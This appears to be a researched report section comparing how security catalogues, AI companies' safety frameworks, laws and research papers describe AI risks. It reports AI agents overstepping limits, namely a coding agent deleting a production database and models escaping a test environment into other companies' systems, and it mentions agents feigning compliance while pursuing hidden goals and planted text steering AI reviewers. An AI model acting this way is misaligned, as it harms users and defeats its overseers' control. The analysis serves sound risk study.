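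A project with outside companies then helped expand ATLAS further. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also began to update ATLAS every month and to publish rapid reports on new incidents. For example, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how a team mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for the techniques that attackers depended on most. Blocking one of those techniques can disrupt several attacks at once. In October, MITRE also updated ATT&CK, its older catalogue, with techniques that target or use AI (*Updates*, 2026).

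OWASP publishes shorter, ranked lists. Its list for applications built on language models came out in a new edition in August 2026.

| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private or secret data | 2 | 2 |
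| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or add-on from elsewhere is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts what the model learns from | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | The system runs up huge costs or slows down for everyone else | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on a convincing wrong answer | 9 | 7 |
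| Hidden context exposure | The model reveals instructions or other text that users shouldn't see | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | There are flaws in the document store that the model searches | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

The rise of excessive agency reflects the spread of agents, which also have their own list. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 security researchers, companies and others. Its ten risks include attackers changing an agent's goals, forging messages between agents and exploiting people's trust in what an agent tells them. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the LLM list now covers models used as a component of an application, while the agent list covers models that act on their own.

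The catalogues have different publishers but share some contributors, so they are less independent than they look. Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson both helped write NIST's taxonomy and sit on the board that reviewed OWASP's agent list. The security company Zenity helped MITRE develop its agent techniques, and its chief technology officer sits on the same board. Sharing scarce experts is sensible, but if all the catalogues omit something, the reason could be that they draw on a few dozen people who read each other's work. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to ATLAS. Five are banks and several are security firms, but none is a consumer group or trade union. These organisations probably know most about attacks on themselves.

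### An adversary and a broken rule

Most of this work assumes that harm requires an adversary and a broken rule. In the July 2026 data for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), all 16 tactic descriptions begin with "The adversary is". NIST's scheme includes the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, all of which would be blank for an accident. STRIDE, a widely used checklist, covers six kinds of threat, such as impersonating someone or gaining unauthorized permissions, and each breaks a rule about who may do what.

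Security experts often state this assumption openly. Rescorla describes a common convention in which "safety" covers unprovoked misbehaviour and "security" covers misbehaviour caused by an attacker, though he finds the line blurry. This division leaves a gap, because neither AI safety researchers nor ethicists have much to offer someone whose agent has deleted the wrong files with no attacker involved.

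Rescorla does discuss such accidents, including an email agent that tried to delete all the messages belonging to a Meta employee who works on alignment. A security professional at Scale AI warns that teams that look only for software bugs will miss how AI really fails, and mentions a grocery chatbot that suggested mixing bleach and ammonia. Larry Maccherone, a software executive, told ReversingLabs that security for agents will come to resemble site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Engineers in that field have always had to deal with accidents.

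OWASP's 2026 list suggests what security experts miss when they focus on attackers. Until then, security practitioners had chosen the ranking by vote. For the new edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. AI systems can give wrong answers without any attacker involved, and those answers can do more damage now that agents act on them.

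The vote still counted for three-quarters of the final score and the incidents for one-quarter. Suppose, for illustration, that one risk scores 90 out of 100 in the vote and 20 in the incidents, while another scores 20 and 90. With those weights, the first gets:

0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 20 = 72.5

The second gets 37.5, so the practitioners' favourite wins easily even though the evidence for the two is exactly reversed. OWASP chose this weighting so that one noisy year of data wouldn't overrule hundreds of experts. That is fair, since a count of incidents doesn't measure how bad they were, and a database of AI harms will probably contain many wrong answers. Voters may also have ranked the risks they considered their own job. If so, the list shows what security teams work on, and it would mislead a company that used it as a guide to everything that could go wrong.

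Harm from authorised use is harder still for security experts to describe. Nobody broke into Michigan's MiDAS system. A security review might have ensured that claimants' bank details were fully protected without examining the formula that accused them of fraud. Rescorla comes close to this problem when he discusses chatbots designed to keep people using them for as long as possible. He puts this harm in his section on malicious model providers, although he notes that a company may not intend to hurt anyone and may just ignore evidence that it is doing so. A threat model can include such a company only if the analyst treats it as an attacker.

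Slow social effects don't fit into threat models or incident databases either, because a threat model covers a particular system and an incident database records events. If customers gradually stop complaining because they expect to reach a machine, the change has no single date and the supplier's logs look normal. Security experts do write about some social harms, especially disinformation, but usually as something a hostile government or a fraudster does on purpose.

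### When the model is the source of harm

The newer catalogues have made the most progress on harm that comes from the model itself. OWASP's longer guide names 15 threats from agents, and Tech Jacks Solutions reports that one is "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors". The last entry on OWASP's short list is "Rogue Agents". According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, this entry concerns what an agent does after it has departed from its purpose, whatever the cause. It includes agents that appear to comply while pursuing a hidden goal, which could describe Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

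The explanation of how an agent goes rogue is much less detailed. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, gives three causes: repeated prompt injections, compromised components and "behavioural drift". Only drift can happen without an attacker, and the slides don't explain it. Yet they illustrate the entry with a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database with no attacker involved. Elsewhere, they cite OpenAI research that links models' false answers to an emphasis on always giving an answer. That is the beginning of an explanation based on training, and safety researchers have developed such explanations in far more detail.

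This places the pathway between the middle and mildest grades of omission. Security experts have named it and explained part of how it happens. They recommend monitoring agents for unusual behaviour and treating it as a company would treat signs of a disloyal employee. That should work against an agent that starts doing odd things, but less well against one that behaves normally until it has a good opportunity. ATLAS has no tactic for an agent that acts on its own account. If people don't study a pathway because it lacks a heading, research on rogue agents should have increased since OWASP added a heading for them.

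The agent list also includes a multi-agent risk, which Sotiropoulos illustrates with an AI system that monitors a network and mistakes harmless traffic for the start of an attack. Other defence agents act on the warning by shutting down parts of the network, which causes the outage the organisation was trying to prevent. An attacker's false alert could set this off, but so could an accidental one. This example is much closer than anything in ATLAS's tactics to the case of the mail screen that trusted the email agent. Still, in the slides' short descriptions of the ten risks, only this one and "Rogue Agents" plainly allow for harm without an attacker.

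### Real attackers and imagined ones

Security experts have also misjudged the attackers they do write about. In a typical academic experiment, a researcher with a copy of an image classifier calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect its answer (the gradient), then makes the changes that mislead it most. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, compared three case studies from industry with recent papers from leading security conferences. Real attackers mostly used simple tricks. For instance, people running fake login pages could get past a detector by altering the logos they had copied. Security teams had therefore given the academics' defences low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted threat models to take account of what an attack costs, since few criminals will pay for a sophisticated method when a simple one works.

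MITRE has since made the gap easier to see. In September 2025, it began labeling each ATLAS technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. By July 2026, collecting publicly available models, data and AI software was labeled "realized", while reading journals and conference papers for information about a target was only "feasible". MITRE had no case of attackers reading such papers, though they may well do so.

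Prompt injection supports the 2022 argument in one way, because the attacker needs only to write a sentence. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked it first for the third year in a row, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this gap to teams working so hard to stop prompt injection that few clear cases reach the public databases. This is plausible, but a high count would have supported the top ranking too, so the explanation needs a separate test. OWASP could compare organisations with strong and weak defences. Alternatively, some records may describe the leak but omit the email that caused it, in which case the classifiers would have filed them under another heading.

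The evidence is better on people who use AI to attack other systems. Anthropic studied accounts that its safeguards and investigators had flagged, with data up to March 2026, and matched 13,873 actions to 482 techniques in ATT&CK, a catalogue of known attack techniques. The actions covered all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics at the time, so these attackers used AI at every stage of an ordinary attack. But the study can't show how often they did something new, because it sorted their actions only into known techniques. It also leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't notice.

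### Why a narrow threat model can help

Security experts have a good reply to the complaint that their stories are too narrow, which is that narrow claims can be tested. For example, a tester can spend a week trying to disprove the claim that a stranger who can only send email can't make the agent release another customer's record, and the supplier can repeat the test after every update. The claim that the agent won't harm customers is too broad to test this way. A shared list of attacks also helps people get started. The consultancy Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a common vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality, though this is based on the firm's own experience and not on measurement.

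Security experts' defences can also protect against failures that their stories don't describe. Limiting the email agent to one record at a time also contains leaks caused by a flaw in training or a misunderstanding. In OWASP (2026), Wilson recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and limiting what it can reach. Rescorla gives the same advice for systems that nobody is attacking. So a count of the failures security experts write about will somewhat understate how much protection their defences provide.

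Maccherone worries that companies will restrict agents too much, because an agent with very few permissions can't find and repair its own security flaws. A bigger limitation is that restricting an agent's actions doesn't prevent harm from its answers. Rescorla cites a researcher who found hidden text in 18 scientific papers, some of it telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. An AI reviewer with no access to email, files or money could still recommend a bad paper.

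## What do AI companies write about, and what do they leave out?

The failure stories in an AI company's frontier safety framework have the most practical effect on the company, because they can delay a product. Most have one of two plots. In one, a customer or a thief uses a model to make a weapon or attack computer systems. In the other, models become so good at AI research, or at evading supervision, that people lose control of them.

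To write a framework, a company starts with a disaster and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. A model that reaches this threshold needs extra safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk, so a path to disaster that has no threshold can't delay a release, even if the company's researchers have written several papers about it.

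### Three frameworks side by side

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, though the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
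| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Risks tracked | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| A threshold for weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
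| A threshold for AI research | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Named but not tracked | Automated research in other fields, such as energy and weapons | Long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats | Misuse by the company's own staff |

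The frameworks agree most on biological weapons and automated AI research. They differ on cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them, while OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that a model had reached the highest cyber level in its framework for the first time. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names cyberattacks beside biological weapons in an essay on AI's main risks. A missing threshold is therefore weak evidence that a company hasn't thought about a risk.

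The companies omit the risks in the bottom row to different degrees. OpenAI has named its five but not yet explained them, because it is still developing threat models. Anthropic has explained why fast automated research on weapons or energy could upset the balance of power between countries, but for now it tests only for automated AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

Even the thresholds with numbers leave a lot to judgement. Suppose that in a normal year, AI developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 9. Anthropic defines a doubling of progress as two such years in one:

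9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling that the company only expects, which would be easier to miss than an 81-fold gain. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

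### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. At the highest risk level for persuasion, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk for the other three.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives the five criteria for inclusion: a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and said persuasion didn't fit. It also thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It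 would handle persuasion through the rules it writes for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk. By early 2025, the company had rated its "deep research" tool as medium in all four risk categories, so persuasion no longer stood out. This weakens the suspicion that persuasion, the category OpenAI dropped, was the one most likely to block a release.

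Google DeepMind did the opposite that September and added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025), the concern was that advanced models could do this at scale. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, including studies with human participants.

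The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Google DeepMind calls its threshold exploratory and the research behind it new. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches it, partly because the harm would build up slowly and people could defend themselves in other ways. Under OpenAI's criteria, that kind of slowness can keep a risk off the list altogether.

OpenAI's criteria are hard to apply to persuasion. Suppose a political party has a model talk to 10 million voters and changes 0.5% of their votes, or 50,000, which is enough to decide a close election. Nobody has died, and the damage has no obvious dollar value. Whether the harm is irreversible is unclear, because voters can choose again in four years unless the winner changes the election rules. A company could reasonably decide that this case meets the criteria or that it doesn't, and that decision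 determines whether it has to test for the problem before a release.

When Google DeepMind and OpenAI write about manipulation, they usually describe it as something done by people outside the company. Google DeepMind lists manipulation under misuse, and OpenAI investigates influence campaigns by its users. Neither account would easily cover a chatbot that its own developer has tuned to keep lonely people talking.

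### What the law put on the list

In May 2026, OpenAI again included manipulation in its published commitments, this time in a separate document about its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) announced that the document covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These are the same four risks that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

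OpenAI's earlier framework remains in force alongside the new one. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI therefore has two lists of risks, and only the one it wrote for regulators includes persuasion.

| Text | Harms it names | How large the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | No fixed number |
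| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Expert-level help with such weapons; cyberattacks or certain serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Such weapons; conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a serious crime if a person did it | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages |

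People who drafted the European code disagreed about what to include. The first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights were on a second list that companies only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made protecting those rights voluntary. The final code kept the four required risks and told companies to look for others themselves. For ethicists, this was a loss, because a company has to assess whether its model could help with a nerve agent but has more freedom to decide whether discrimination is serious enough to count.

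In the United States, the arguments were more about what companies would have to do. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without accounting for whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a risky setting. SB 53 also concentrates on the largest developers, but mainly requires them to publish information and report incidents. New York's legislature had wanted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's.

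California's requirement of a single incident excludes many of the stories that ethicists tell. Suppose software built on a frontier model wrongly costs 100,000 people $20,000 each in benefits over several years. The total is $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but it comes from 100,000 separate decisions, none of which is a cyberattack or an escape. The requirement also excludes catastrophes that build up gradually.

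The EU AI Act and both state laws were based partly on company frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. When companies then write compliance documents from those laws, they can repeat a gap from the original frameworks, now with legal approval. Slovic and colleagues' experiments with pruned fault trees suggest that few readers will notice the gap. But the European code also shows that a law can restore something a company has removed. The code may also have influenced Google DeepMind, which added manipulation to its framework two months after the final code came out, though the company cited its own research.

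### Other policies for other harms

All three companies reply that their frameworks were never meant to cover every risk. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind similarly points to its wider responsibility practices. OpenAI's five criteria limit its framework to severe dangers that it can measure.

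This is a sensible way to organise the work. A framework with 200 thresholds would need 200 sets of tests, and testing for rude answers might delay testing for biological weapons. The other policies also have real content. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathers the rules on deceptive campaigns in one section, after state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used the company's models to run fake accounts and news sites. It also clarifies the rules for high-risk uses in health and finance, and adds controls for an AI that takes physical actions by itself.

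However, a usage policy mostly restricts customers, while a framework restricts the company. If a customer runs fake accounts, Anthropic can ban that customer and keep selling the model. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may have to delay its release or pay for more safeguards. Moving a risk from the framework to the usage policy therefore shifts much of the burden from the company to other people. That can be fair, since a propaganda office is to blame for its own propaganda. But no customer breaks a rule when a product works as designed and harms the person using it.

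Some harms appear in a third place, the company's proposals for legislation. OpenAI (2026) includes young people's safety, deepfakes and help for workers who lose their jobs in its public policy agenda. Governments have to do much of this work, but OpenAI can act on young people's safety long before a legislature does.

Requiring a risk to be measurable has another weakness, because companies influence which risks can be measured. Google DeepMind studied manipulation by having people talk to its models. If OpenAI had been the only company to consider the problem, persuasion would have seemed inherently hard to measure, when the lack of good tests was partly the result of a spending decision.

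### What company researchers publish

Research papers give some idea of whether other teams cover what the frameworks leave out. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, about one in eight (1,178) dealt with safety and reliability. The comparison included five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

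The companies' papers increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, especially alignment, testing and evaluation. They gave less attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. The comparison also showed large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, false answers and copyright.

Several of these gaps concern products that companies already sell. A company can test a model for dangerous knowledge in a laboratory, but to find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent, it has to follow users for months. Companies have the records for this, but university researchers usually don't. If a company's study finds that its product does harm, the company may have to publish the finding or explain in court why it didn't.

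A company may study addictive features carefully without publishing what it finds. Its users might then be safer than the counts suggest, but outsiders couldn't check the findings or build on them. The figures also stop in March 2025, before AI agents were in wide use. Giving outside researchers access to data on how people use the models would fill some of the gaps and show whether the companies had already filled others.

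Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*. (Nur Ahmed, who led the study, is not the Ahmed who led the ethnography of AI safety.) A version revised in January 2026 draws on more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations. It defines responsible AI research as the study of AI's ethical, social and legal sides. Leading AI companies published much less of this research than conventional AI research, and less of it than leading universities did. They also wrote about fewer distinct topics.

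Companies' patents rarely cited this research, which is only moderate evidence that it has little effect on products. A company that makes its hiring software fairer may have nothing to patent, and patents cite whatever is legally relevant to an invention. The narrow range of topics is more informative, because we would expect it if companies choose research questions that fit their products and reputations. Companies may also be leaving the other questions to universities, as they often do in other sciences. That explanation is weak for addictive features as long as the companies keep the data to themselves.

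### When the company is the cause

AI companies write a good deal about their own competition, power and mistakes. If communities avoid stories in which they are to blame, we would expect these companies to say little about all three, and about their sources of income.

| Pathway | In the frameworks | In other company documents |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Mainly a reason why one company can't promise much alone | Essays and policy proposals |
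| Concentration of power | Anthropic recommends limits on insiders; Google DeepMind relies on ordinary controls | Anthropic's constitution for its models |
| Failures inside the company | Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover risky internal use; OpenAI plans to extend its framework | Anthropic's risk reports; OpenAI's incident statements |
| Harm from the business model | Absent | Some rules about how models should treat users |

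**Racing.** In the first version of its policy in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. It dropped this promise in version 3, in February 2026, arguing that if one company stopped and the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a dangerous model if, for example, it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

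The framework therefore discusses racing, but mainly to explain why the promises are weaker. The argument is hard to refute and easy for competitors to copy. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it has set conditions for doing so. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it decides whether a release adds much risk.

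Suppose three companies are about to release equally dangerous models. The yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% if no model is released and 5% if at least one is. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, because the other two will release theirs anyway. By this reasoning, no company is responsible for the increase of four percentage points. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. It requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, and requires its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on this kind of comparison with other companies.

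In late 2026, the companies began to treat the speed of the race as a danger in itself. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks that summer, and in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* it called on companies and governments to pace frontier AI development together. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic will write a policy on how fast AI development should go. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement.

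Anthropic gave something up by pausing, so the pause is better evidence than an essay. But Amodei still considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might get ahead. Others want the company to take more of the blame. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, describe a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking with more than 1,000 signatories, published the day before the company sold shares to the public and raised over $81 billion. Their own organisation led the statement, so their account is not neutral. Still, investors who have paid that much will expect growth, and none of the three frameworks has a threshold for shareholder pressure.

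**Concentration of power.** Anthropic comes closest to writing about the AI-enabled coups that safety researchers have described. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies make sure even malicious employees, explicitly including the chief executive, can't use models to cause a catastrophe. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access limits sufficient against insiders for now.

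According to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026), the company also narrowed its protection against insiders in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. But in its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. That refusal could stop one rogue executive with an ordinary account, but it would be much less useful against a group that could retrain the model.

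**Failures inside the company.** AI companies' safety frameworks originally focused on what happens when a model reaches the public. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment while the company was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned down. They got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and covers training as well as release.

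Google DeepMind's framework already covers high-risk internal use and may require extra monitoring for it. Anthropic discusses the subject at length in its *Risk Report* (2026), where it argues that its threat modelling is sufficient and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Companies rarely defend the completeness of their own failure stories, and doing so gives outsiders a claim to challenge. Claude's review adds less, since a model with the flaws under discussion might also be a poor judge of them.

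The companies also report small failures. In 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy, including finishing tests three days late. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's current version, welcomes its stricter security standard but objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. A company that misjudges a model may also misjudge the evidence of its mistake, so outside reviews such as METR's are a better safeguard than more internal checks.

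The clearest omission is **harm from the business model**. Suppose a company earns more when people use its chatbot for longer, and trains the chatbot on signals that favour long conversations. Some users then sleep less and see fewer friends. No attacker is involved, the model hasn't escaped, and the harm to each person is far too small for the company's safety framework to cover. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to encourage unhealthy dependence, but the company could follow its framework without ever checking whether that instruction worked.

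A lack of evidence is a poor excuse, because AI companies could collect the evidence themselves. Technology companies routinely give different users two versions of a product to see which one people use more. An AI company could similarly compare a chatbot that suggests ending long conversations with one that doesn't, ask volunteers in both groups about their sleep and friendships, and decide how much harm it would accept before changing the product.

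## Which risks are missing when papers and frameworks are counted?

Few published lists of AI risks mention harm from interactions between AI systems, and almost none mention harm to AI systems themselves, which would matter if they could suffer. Researchers found these gaps by sorting 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Two other teams counted papers to see how often safety researchers and ethicists work together and which risks each group studies. These counts can show whether the omissions in a few well-known documents are typical, but not why anyone left a risk out.

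### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 terms from safety research or 102 from ethics, then had a language model discard those that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both.

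They then built a co-authorship network, linking any two people who had written a paper together. They left out people with only one paper, leaving 4,564 authors. They measured homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, as the share of links between two authors from the same camp. That share was 83.1%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if two camps of equal size picked their co-authors at random.

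The figures for each camp are lower. Safety researchers have 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethicists have 68.2% with other ethicists. All three percentages fit together if, for every 100 links between the camps, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83%

This sum has no category for people who belong to both camps. Yet half the authors in the network matched terms from both lists, so Roytburg and Miller must have either ignored their links or assigned each of them to one camp. Either way, their summary that over 80% of collaborations stay within safety or ethics makes the fields look more separate than they are.

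Labelling authors by their papers causes another problem, because a joint paper both links two authors and counts towards each one's label. Two people who write a paper about biased hiring software will probably be linked as "ethicists" even if neither has a settled field, especially if each has written only one other paper. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers that the other didn't help to write.

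The keywords are crude. Roytburg and Miller tested them on 225 papers they had already sorted by hand. The safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers, but also 41% of the papers that weren't about safety. The ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of the papers that weren't about ethics. The language model removed most of these mistakes, and human annotators agreed with more than 90% of the decisions they checked. But the keywords still determined which camp a paper was put in. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could turn up in almost any technical paper, and the ethics list includes "AI regulation", which plenty of safety researchers write about.

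The best-known finding from this study is about the people who connect safety and ethics research. In their abstract, published in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers. Their results table, however, is about authors, and shows that the best-connected 5% are on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethicist. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the shortest chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, and very little from a divide between safety and ethics.

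The share of pairs connected within five links gives better evidence of a divide. It was 16.9% for pairs of one safety researcher and one ethicist, compared with the 21.5% that shuffled labels would produce. However, it was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and only 15.0% for pairs of ethicists, so ethicists were slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. This suggests that the safety researchers are fairly close-knit and the ethicists are scattered, which fits ethnographers' reports of the safety community's shared forums, funders and career advice.

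Co-authorship shows how easily someone who knows about a risk might bring it to the other field, but not which risks each field leaves out. People also learn by reading their colleagues' work, and this study didn't count citations. Finding the missing risks requires looking at what the papers are about.

### Risks that only one field studies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,550 papers by risk (3,555 in the version revised in October 2026). After exploring the papers by computer, they drew up 60 narrow categories of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories. They did this twice, first using only the categories from the paper's own field and then using all of them.

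Most of the ethics research was about discrimination, toxic language and exclusion, and the most frequent topic was biased automated decisions. Safety researchers wrote most often about systems that developers had designed or measured badly, for instance by fitting a model too closely to one dataset.

Only ethicists paid much attention to the risks of algorithms that manage people at work, decisions that people can't challenge, and data that companies collect without consent. The same was true of AI's unequal effects on the climate and environment, conflicts between people with different values, and systems that are fair by some measure but seem unfair to the people being judged.

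Safety researchers were almost alone in writing about outsiders who tamper with the rewards used to train an agent, agents that try dangerous actions while learning, and AI that repeatedly improves itself. They also wrote nearly all the work on mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own, and on models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Ethicists also rarely wrote about collusion between AI systems.

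This could be a sensible division of labour, but it would leave some people without help from either side. In an invented case, two landlords use AI agents to set rents, and the agents learn to keep rents high without being told to. A safety researcher could study how the agents came to collude, and an ethicist could study how a tenant might appeal against a decision. But these landlords' tenants have no individual decision to appeal, and they may never find out that the agents colluded.

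Selective recruitment could explain ethicists' lack of work on collusion, but they may also know about the safety research and be happy to leave the subject to others. Their citations could help separate these explanations, because an ethicist who deliberately leaves collusion to safety researchers should at least be able to name some of their work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, usually for different reasons.

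| Shared risk | What ethicists tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| People can't understand how a system works | Can the person affected use the explanation? | What is happening inside the model? |
| Developers misjudge what a system needs to do or can do | Where do people and the system misunderstand each other? | What did the design get wrong? |
| Benchmarks are unreliable | Do they measure fairness? | Do they measure robustness and dangerous abilities? |
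| Governance is too weak | Who is liable? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Nobody knows what data a model learned from | Did the developer take people's work, or illegal material? | What has the model memorised? |
| Conditions change after training | Is the system still fair? | Does it still work? |
| People misuse AI | Can someone use it to impersonate a person? | Can an attacker get past its safeguards? |

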